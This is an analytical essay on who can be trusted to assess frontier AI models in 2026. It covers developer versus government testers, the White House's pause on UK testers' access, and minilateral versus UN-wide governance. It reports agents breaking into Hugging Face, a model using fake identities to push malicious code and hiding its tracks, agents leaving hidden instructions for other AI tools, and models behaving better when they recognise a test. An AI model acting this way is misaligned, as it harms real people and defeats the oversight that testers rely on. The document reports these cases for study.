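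In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect the tip and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The public learned of the tip at least ten weeks after Claude submitted it.

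About eight weeks passed between late May, when OpenAI's team first saw forbidden internet access, and the company's first public statement. OpenAI looks much faster if the count starts with the break-in, since it disclosed its role ten days later. The rest of the company did not respond properly to the people who saw the early signs, whereas Anthropic took weeks to notice the tip.

The size of an incident probably affects how soon a company finds it. OpenAI's agents crashed an internal service and attacked a company that had its own security team, and both actions left traces that people were likely to investigate. A single false tip in a spam folder gave nobody an obvious reason to look. Small incidents can still be useful warnings, because working around a restriction in the same way could do much more damage on another website.

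Tucker and colleagues had argued a few days earlier that AI companies use reports of startling machine behaviour to hype their models. That suspicion is more plausible for a sophisticated network attack than for a false murder tip, which did nothing to advertise Claude's abilities. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an embarrassing case. But the public knows only about incidents that companies or their victims have found and disclosed, and cannot tell from these how many others went unnoticed.

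## Is a government's assessment more trustworthy than a company's?

After the Hugging Face breach, the public learned what had happened inside OpenAI from records that OpenAI had kept and selected. A government tester seems an obvious remedy, because it has no model to sell. The argument for trusting its assessment above the developer's has four premises:

1. A developer gains when its own assessment is favourable.
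2. A government tester does not.
3. The government tester sees enough of the model to judge it.
4. Its tests are competent and measure what they are meant to measure.

Based on the record up to December 2026, government testers have less reason than developers to want a good result. But they can easily lose access to the models, and their tests have gone wrong in much the same ways as the companies' tests. Impartiality alone does not make an assessment trustworthy, since an impartial tester with three days and a faulty test can reach a less accurate conclusion than a biased developer who has watched the model for months.

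### What a developer gains from a good result

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that safety evaluation results help the company decide whether a model is ready to release, which safeguards it needs and what the next round of safety training should cover. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a particular set of tests. A developer can therefore choose tests on which the new model does well and make a flattering claim without writing anything false.

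False reassurance can hurt a developer, however. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and a developer that had published a clean assessment shortly before such an incident would have to defend it in court. But fear of exposure deters false claims only where outsiders can discover them, so it should have much more effect on claims about attacks on other companies' systems than on claims about unreleased models.

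Companies do publish findings that hurt them. In October 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had shown "a severe form of dishonesty" during a British government test, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). This is weak evidence of candour, because UK AISI had already named the model in August. Anthropic's account of four incidents in other cybersecurity evaluations is stronger evidence. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases, had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and reported finding nothing else as severe.

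Dishonesty and failed safeguards, like the false murder tip, are poor advertisements for a model, even though some commentators suspected that the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the models' power, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. Readers should therefore give the most weight to a developer's bad news about behaviour and safeguards, and be most sceptical of its good news about them.

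### What a government gains

UK AISI earns nothing from a model's release, but the government it belongs to is less detached. When the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, the UK government announced that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards, and conceded in the same sentence that every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. The optimism had a basis, since the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But the government could have put the remaining vulnerability first if it had wanted to warn the public.

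Britain also has reasons to emphasise danger. Prime Minister Andy Burnham is trying to make the country a world leader in regulating AI, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Britain has a growing industry that tests and certifies AI systems. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the industry contributes 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, and cites a government estimate that the annual figure could reach nearly £20 billion by 2030 with the right policies. A testing institute's budget also depends on its subject seeming important.

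The American government has a more direct stake. Its testing centre must also defend American developers against foreign regulation, and in June 2026 the administration decided who could use two of the newest models. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved, and that Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Some of President Trump's allies blamed Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for making closer scrutiny necessary.

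There is no public evidence that American testers have changed a result to please their superiors. But officials whose administration is quarrelling with one developer would find it hard to prove that they had treated that developer and its rivals alike. A foreign partner can make their results more credible. For example, the finding that China's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models suited the American government, but it is easier to believe because British testers did half the work.

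### How British testers lost access in September 2026

*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 9 September 2026) reports that Anthropic left UK AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad.

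On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes the story to a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy.

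*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports two reasons the official gave Politico. The administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

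The security argument has some merit. If a model can find flaws in software that the whole country uses, a government may want time to repair them before more people have the model. That would justify a short delay for foreign testers. But the companies did not hold their September releases until the British had tested the models, and Kelly counted Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second unsubmitted model in a month. The official also said the policy was for Americans to review every new frontier model first. If so, the policy was either new or loosely applied, because British testers had examined Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 before their release.

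The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, and credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reuters asked Trump's representatives and the two companies for comment but got no immediate reply (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). The public thus learned of both the request and its reversal from newspapers.

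Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models, because the institute had already missed Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, 32 days before the reversal.

The episode showed that the institute depends on the US government, as well as on developers, for access to models. Anthropic had let it test earlier models but withheld access this time after the US government asked it to. Kommersant quotes Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. As long as US officials can restrict access on those grounds, the institute's testing depends partly on a British minister's personal contacts.

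### Whether the need for goodwill buys silence

A tester that can lose its access has a reason to soften its criticism. It can do so without falsifying anything, by leaving out a model's name, reporting a weakness only in private, or studying subjects that embarrass nobody. METR acknowledged the same pressure when it wrote that criticising a company's redactions could lead to it losing future access.

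Parts of UK AISI's record are consistent with such caution. By one early count in the business magazine Raconteur, the institute had published detailed evaluations of only two models and withheld the names of 22 others it had tested. Testers had made 1.8 million attempts to break those models' safeguards or get them to do illicit tasks. They found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours and got round every model's safeguards, but without the names, customers could not tell which model was the worst. On 12 October 2026, the day after the Telegraph's report, the institute published its post saying it did not want to impose requirements on developers. The same day, Narayan was due to say in a speech that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

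There is stronger evidence that AISI still criticises developers by name. In August it named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its account of an incident in its own tests. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story and while access was still in doubt, it published its unfavourable results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. If AISI had been staying silent in exchange for access, it would have had good reason to delay that post. After access returned, it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

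No public evidence supports the idea that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 to punish the institute for its August report, though one might infer this from the order of events. The White House's request also covered OpenAI, and in October Anthropic published its own investigation of Mythos 5 alongside the institute's.

It is harder to know what UK AISI chose not to publish. In December 2025 the institute wrote that developers kept working with it because its evaluations were rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk. This may well be true, since developers get free expert testing, but an institute that relies on their cooperation could still lose it by publishing findings they dislike. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models, a statement that would have been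 riskier for a serving official to make.

### The institute's own incident

In late July 2026, UK AISI staff ran seven models on a new simulated network and an existing one to compare the two networks. To measure the models' full ability, they gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July, some agents acted against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes.

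| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the change. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and left hidden instructions for other people's AI tools to pick up. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm had been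 narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left messages, accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often each model would start such an attack unprompted.

The causes resemble those of the Hugging Face breach. Errors in some prompts led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. The agents had no instructions to leave real people alone. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, so the activity continued until 28 July, when a general security alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The institute admitted it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier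 models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

UK AISI had also had a warning. In its 21 July post on cheating, it described an earlier cyber test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. The attacks on real people began four days after the post appeared.

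UK AISI staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, and the institute disclosed the incident a week later, on 4 August. It invited METR to review the incident and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Before resuming most testing around the start of October, it restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. New checks should confirm that each task has a legitimate solution.

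The pause overlapped with the loss of access. For most of September, the institute could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 even if Anthropic had supplied the model.

Faulty tests also produce faulty measurements. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A failure on a task with no solution doesn't show what the model can do, but it still lowers the score. Testers might never notice the error unless an incident draws attention to it. In 2026 agents reached real systems from tests by OpenAI, by a partner of Anthropic and by UK AISI, so the government testers were not clearly more competent.

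### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-built test may reveal only how a model behaves when it suspects that someone is testing it. AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. This suspicion may not have changed the model's behavior, which the figure doesn't measure.

Anthropic's own measure is narrower. Its investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without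 such an estimate, readers cannot correct the safety results for the model's awareness.

One small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when it is told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, chosen because it had been the most revealing, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. If the direction does, a model that recognises a safety test will look better than it is.

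A model can also wrongly believe that real people are part of a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations at UK AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model has written that nothing is real.

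Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Either would produce good test scores, but only better training would make a model safer in ordinary use, so more tests that a model can recognise will not settle the disagreement.

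Models' ability to notice tests is a bigger problem for government testers than for developers. OpenAI reports that its newer models increasingly notice tests, and it also monitors models during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model doing real work for OpenAI's staff has less reason to suspect a test. UK AISI mostly sees models in its own test environments, which models can recognize. In April 2026, it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite initial countermeasures. That month, UK AISI also found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in the models it tested, but it listed growing test awareness as one limit of its method.

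### Whether several assessors do better than one

If every assessor has weaknesses, several assessors may catch one another's mistakes. Suppose a single assessor misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. Three assessors whose mistakes were independent would all miss it in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that in 10% of cases the model hides the ability from every test. One assessor then misses it in 28% of cases, and three together miss it in about 10.7%. Adding more assessors cannot bring the figure below 10%.

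The value of an extra assessor therefore depends on how many of its errors have the same causes as other assessors' errors. No published study appears to measure this for AI testers, but some shared causes are visible.

If a developer limits every outside tester's access to the same few days with the same version of a model, they will all miss whatever takes longer to find. The White House's request would have gone further by leaving American agencies as the only government testers before release, with no British result to compare with theirs.

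Several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report, and the Network's members are agreeing on common practices. Sharing software and practices makes scores comparable and helps teams find mistakes, as it did when Singapore's mathematics score came out too low. But a flaw in the shared software, or a task that models had learned to recognise, would mislead every institute that relied on it. To reduce this risk, institutes could share their procedures but keep some tasks private.

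Suppliers can spread errors too. One evaluation partner built all the tests behind the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed. If that partner had sold the same tests to a government, the government's tests would have had the same configuration error. Assessors also increasingly use the developers' models to read the evidence, as Anthropic did with Claude and METR did with OpenAI's models. If those models tend to miss some kinds of misconduct, assessors who depend on them will miss them too.

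Agreement between two assessors is most convincing when their interests favour different answers. A developer that wants to sell a model and a government that wants its national industry to win might both welcome a low estimate of the danger, so their agreement would be weak evidence. Anthropic and a British institute have less reason to want the same answer, so their shared judgement of Mythos 5 is more convincing. However, both studied the same incident, so their agreement about what happened in July is less informative than their dispute over why newer models did better.

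Some of the most independent evidence in 2026 came from people who were not acting as assessors and did not need a developer's permission to see what AI agents were doing. Hugging Face stopped and disclosed an intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and a GitHub maintainer rejected code that Mythos 5 was trying to get approved.

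## Broad consensus or faster, narrower action

Even a reliable assessment has little effect until governments accept it, and models keep improving while they decide. Since Bletchley, governments have tried to get as many countries as possible to agree on the evidence, through the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN Panel. Some have also worked in pairs and small groups, which exclude most countries but can act sooner.

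### The case for breadth

The case for broad consensus is that governments act only on findings from sources they accept, and they are more likely to accept a source if people from their own region took part. On this view, the delay does little harm, so it is worth waiting for a report that nearly every state can use.

UN officials make this case most openly. At the launch of the Panel's preliminary report, Secretary-General António Guterres described its science as "drawn from every region, and available to every government", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Mila reported that the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, presented the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that develop no AI. Academic research also supports the case. Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues found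 in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006) that an assessment influences people who consider it relevant, credible and legitimate. Wide participation helps mainly with legitimacy, the sense that the process was fair to those it affects.

The obvious objection to the first step is that governments with their own testers do not wait for others before acting. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the American government had OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 because it wanted time to assess the model before the public release on 9 July. No international body had commented on the model by then.

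But few governments could do the same. The United Nations' preliminary report cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and adds that even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to follow the technology. Governments without their own testers have to rely on someone else's assessment. Governments that want to act together also need the same facts, because if they rely on separate secret tests, they may never agree that a model has become dangerous. The first step therefore holds for joint action and for most countries, though not for the United States acting alone.

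Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called the realities in the report "impossible to set aside", according to a United Nations press release. But the American government had voted against the Panel even though two Americans sit on it, so participation did not win over the state with the most frontier developers. Defenders of the Panel can correctly answer that Washington objected to the UN's mandate and had not yet seen any findings, but this also means that no choice of experts would have won its support.

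The Panel has had a warmer reception in China. A research centre at Fudan University, in *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), put "consensus" in its headline and pointed out that the members came from all five UN regional groups. However, one university centre does not speak for the Chinese government, and praising a report is much easier than acting on it.

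### The evidence dilemma

Whether the delay matters depends on a problem that both international bodies call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly. Bengio and colleagues write that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The UN Panel focuses almost entirely on the second mistake. It says policymakers need evidence, but by the time they have it "it might be too late". Guterres made the same point, saying that the consequences of waiting were getting worse.

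The Panel gives too little attention to the first mistake. If a government had decided in 2023 to regulate only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, its rule would miss some of the progress it was meant to cover, because improvements now come increasingly from work done after the initial training. Officials who had built an agency around the rule might be reluctant to start again.

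The dilemma by itself does not favour either broad consensus or faster action. Weak evidence can justify a measure only if it is inexpensive and governments can easily reverse it.

Some measures also produce the missing evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends reporting systems that generate evidence and more transparency from frontier developers. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell similarly warned that a high standard of proof can become a reason for never acting, and wanted governments to begin with rules that reveal the risks. A duty to report incidents would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small, because governments would learn that from the reports. It could still fail in the way Bengio and colleagues describe, if the first version required the wrong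 information and every later version copied it.

### What the delay costs

The age of a report's evidence gives a rough measure of how far the report lags behind current AI systems. If the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long a person would need for it, doubles every *d* months, then a report whose evidence is *t* months old understates the current length by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). The UN Panel cites a study that puts *d* between four and seven months for certain software tasks.

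The first full Safety Report was completed on 5 December 2024. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Just before then, the evidence in the first edition was 14 months old. In 14 months, something that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 4, and by a factor of about 11 if it doubles every four months.

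| What a reader relied on | Age of evidence | Factor if *d* = 7 months | Factor if *d* = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second edition, on publication | 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| First edition, just before the first Key Update | 10 months | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Second edition, in December 2026 | 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |
| First edition, just before the second | 14 months | 4 | 11 |

The second edition used evidence published before December 2025. If the third follows in February 2027, after the same interval as before, the gap between the evidence cutoff and the next edition will again reach 14 months.

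Increasing the second edition's half-hour coding tasks by a factor of 3.3 gives tasks of about an hour and forty minutes, and a factor of 8 gives four hours. The edition also provides an independent check on this range. The figure was under 10 minutes a year earlier, so task length more than tripled in 12 months, which implies a doubling time below about seven and a half months.

The range may already be too slow, given METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. METR's main public measure does not necessarily change at the same rate as task length. But if doubling times for task length halved, every factor in the table would be squared, and the worst case would rise from 11 to 128.

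These figures concern only software tasks, and a model that can work for eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. They also matter only to people who depend on the report. In April 2026, UK AISI had its own results on Claude Mythos Preview, while a government without testers had only the report's figure of half-hour coding tasks. Delay therefore does the most harm to the countries that broad consensus is supposed to serve.

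Other findings stay accurate for longer. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) lists three main results from the update. Skilled attackers could get past a model's safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leaders. More companies had adopted risk management frameworks, but nobody knew how well these worked. The finding on open-weight models was still correct in July 2026, when UK AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, and the uncertainty about frameworks had hardly changed by the end of the year.

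The judgement that later events most undermined was that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In July, five months after it appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped them, so the judgement may still be literally true, but a minister who had read only that sentence would have been badly prepared for the break-in.

The claim that delay does little harm is therefore wrong about capabilities and closer to the truth about safeguards and institutions. Supporters of breadth have a good reply: short updates can be published between the full reports. The table shows that the first Key Update, which covered capabilities, came out when the evidence in the first edition was 10 months old, which limited the factor to between 2.7 and 5.7.

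### The case for a small group

Moisés Naím's essay *Minilateralism* (2009) makes the best-known case for small groups over broad consensus. It proposes bringing together the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest possible effect on a problem. Applied to frontier AI, the argument is that a few states host nearly all the developers, that a small group can agree sooner and on more specific measures, and that other states will follow once the group has acted.

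The figures support the first claim. According to the United Nations report, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States and China together accounted for 94 of the 107 models, or 88%.

Yet countries where no company trains frontier models also matter. The same report lists steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market, such as the Dutch firm ASML for the most advanced chip-making machines and TSMC, in Taiwan, for making the chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could slow AI development even without hosting a frontier developer. Victims of misuse may live anywhere, and anyone can run an open-weight model once its developer has published it. Supporters of small groups could point out that adding a few supplier countries still leaves far fewer than 193, but China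 would be very unlikely to accept a Taiwanese government delegation.

The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because a group's size is a poor guide to how easily it agrees. At the Seoul summit, the larger group of ministers produced a more specific text on severe risk than the smaller group of leaders. China was in neither group, so the members of each had relatively little to fear from one another.

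The first two claims are in tension here. The United States and Britain can agree within months, but Britain has few frontier developers of its own. The United States and China host most of the developers, but each suspects the other of using safety to gain an advantage. Naím's smallest useful group may therefore be slow to agree.

The American and British institutes made a good start at getting other countries to follow them. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reports that when they agreed to test models together in April 2024, they also promised to seek similar agreements with other countries. The Network held its first meeting later that year. But all its members were already on good terms with Washington, and they joined a forum for comparing methods, which required little of them. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, welcomed the 2024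 agreement but warned that it would be effective globally only if it brought in others, particularly in Europe.

Small groups can also shrink, as when the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from its closest partners, the British testers. When only two governments are involved and they rely on goodwill, there is no third party to remind them of what they agreed.

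### What the narrow measures delivered

| Measure | Who took part | Time taken | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | G7 countries and the EU | About 5 months, from May to October 2023 | Voluntary practices for developers |
| Testing agreement | US and UK institutes | 5 months after Bletchley | Joint tests, shared methods, possible exchanges of staff |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | US and China | 4 months, from May to September 2026 | Alerts about serious incidents; talks on risks and benefits |
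| First Key Update | Safety Report team | 9 months after the first full edition | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| Brief on AI agents | 40 members of the UN Panel | 26 days after the main reports it used | One incident and the danger of losing control |

For comparison, UN member states promised to create the Panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and its first report came out 21 months later.

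The US–UK agreement took effect immediately and led to joint testing. The two countries' institutes planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, but they went further and tested two models before release. They published the first results seven months after the signing. Because the institutes already worked together, they could assess China's Kimi K3 within a week of its launch in July 2026.

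The G7 agreed about as quickly but followed up much more slowly. The OECD's questionnaire came sixteen months after the code of conduct, which set no level of risk at which developers should stop.

The talks between the United States and China matter more than either, because the developers are in those two countries. Officials from both discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping returned to the idea of an official dialogue but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). By early September the Americans had a specific subject in mind, cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026).

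On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue had been established and that Washington had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi then met in Washington. As of 25 September, the summit appeared to have ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The next day, both governments confirmed the incident channel and a dialogue in November (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would also share testing methods (The Straits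 Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the alert system requires the two governments to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other strategically. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures could help each side find out what had happened before it assumed the worst, which is the best argument for a narrow measure between rivals. If AI agents from one country attacked servers in the other, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim's government would urgently need to know whether anyone had ordered the attack.

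Earlier hotlines have a discouraging record. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that the new channel would be used effectively, and Lim and Kok noted that companies were not part of it. That gap could be serious because a government cannot warn another about an incident that the company has not yet recognised, and OpenAI needed several days to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face breach.

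The two sides may also want different things from the talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued them partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, which gives them a reason to share as little as possible about how they test AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, they went beyond Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 pledge, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN Panel could not have done the preparatory work for such an agreement, because its mandate excludes military AI.

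Bessent left the scope of the pledge unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The second phrase would leave many smaller decisions to machines. He also did not describe any way to verify the pledge. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military use.

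On this record, small groups agree months faster, and sometimes more than a year faster, but their texts are no more binding than the summit declarations. The last two rows of the table, the Key Updates and the Panel's brief, suggest that narrowing the subject can also save time while keeping a wide membership.

### The ozone treaty as a test

The ozone treaties are old enough to show whether a narrow subject or a wide membership mattered more. In March 1985 about 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, promising research and cooperation but no cuts in the chemicals that scientists suspected of damaging the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1986 the World Meteorological Organization, NASA and other agencies published a joint assessment by about 150 scientists from 11 countries. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which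 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments agreed to the cuts before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica.

The protocol also had expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. They divided the work into atmospheric science, the effects on people and nature, and the available technology and its costs. After the first reviews, in 1989, governments agreed to end CFC use altogether, and later brought the deadline forward to 1996. The technology panel included many experts from the industries that used the chemicals, who knew which replacements would work.

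Countries agreed to cuts in 1987 but not in 1985. Membership cannot explain the difference, because the two groups were about the same size and both consisted largely of industrial countries. The 1987 text was more specific, and the science behind it was stronger. Neither the 1986 assessment nor the first treaty came close to representing the world.

Broad membership became essential later, because China and India had not signed and their growing use of refrigerators could eventually have cancelled out the cuts made elsewhere. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the members had created a fund to pay developing countries' costs. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of these restrictions was central to the treaty's success. By 2009 every UN member had ratified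 the protocol. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040.

China and India joined because the existing members gave them money and a reason to fear exclusion. This history counts against one claim on each side of the AI debate: that countries join because their scientists helped to write a report, and that they simply follow the first movers. None of the small-group measures on AI contains similar incentives.

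AI is a harder problem. Governments could count CFCs in tonnes, and DuPont, the largest producer, could sell replacements. Nobody can offer a developer a harmless substitute for a more capable model. The timetable would not transfer either, because if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a four-year-old review would understate it by a factor of more than 100. The order of events does carry over. A limited group began with a specific demand and then made it worthwhile for everyone else to join.

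### What is lost when countries are missing

China is absent from the Network and the Seoul agreements, yet Chinese companies build the leading open-weight models. An alliance of Western testers can evaluate these models after launch, as with Kimi K3, but it has no agreement under which the developers would withhold the weights.

China's absence also weakens restraint elsewhere. Lim and Kok quote a September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown to improve safety and also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". As long as no agreement includes China, any American developer or politician can reject a limit by arguing that it would help Beijing. Including China would remove that argument only if compliance could be verified, but it would at least allow the parties to negotiate verification.

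Developing countries can provide information that rich countries may lack. The United Nations report notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. A scam in East Africa, for example, might use mobile money and a local language that the developer's filters handle poorly. Most research on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking places, so a small group of rich countries would have little reason to notice the gaps. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that its conversation leaves out much of humanity, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI.

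Much of this loss can be avoided without giving every government a seat. Researchers can study fraud in Swahili, as the Network has done, without a General Assembly vote. Consent is harder to replace, because countries that had no say in the rules will have less reason to help if governments ever want every country to report incidents or turn away developers fleeing stricter rules.

### Whether consensus weakens the wording

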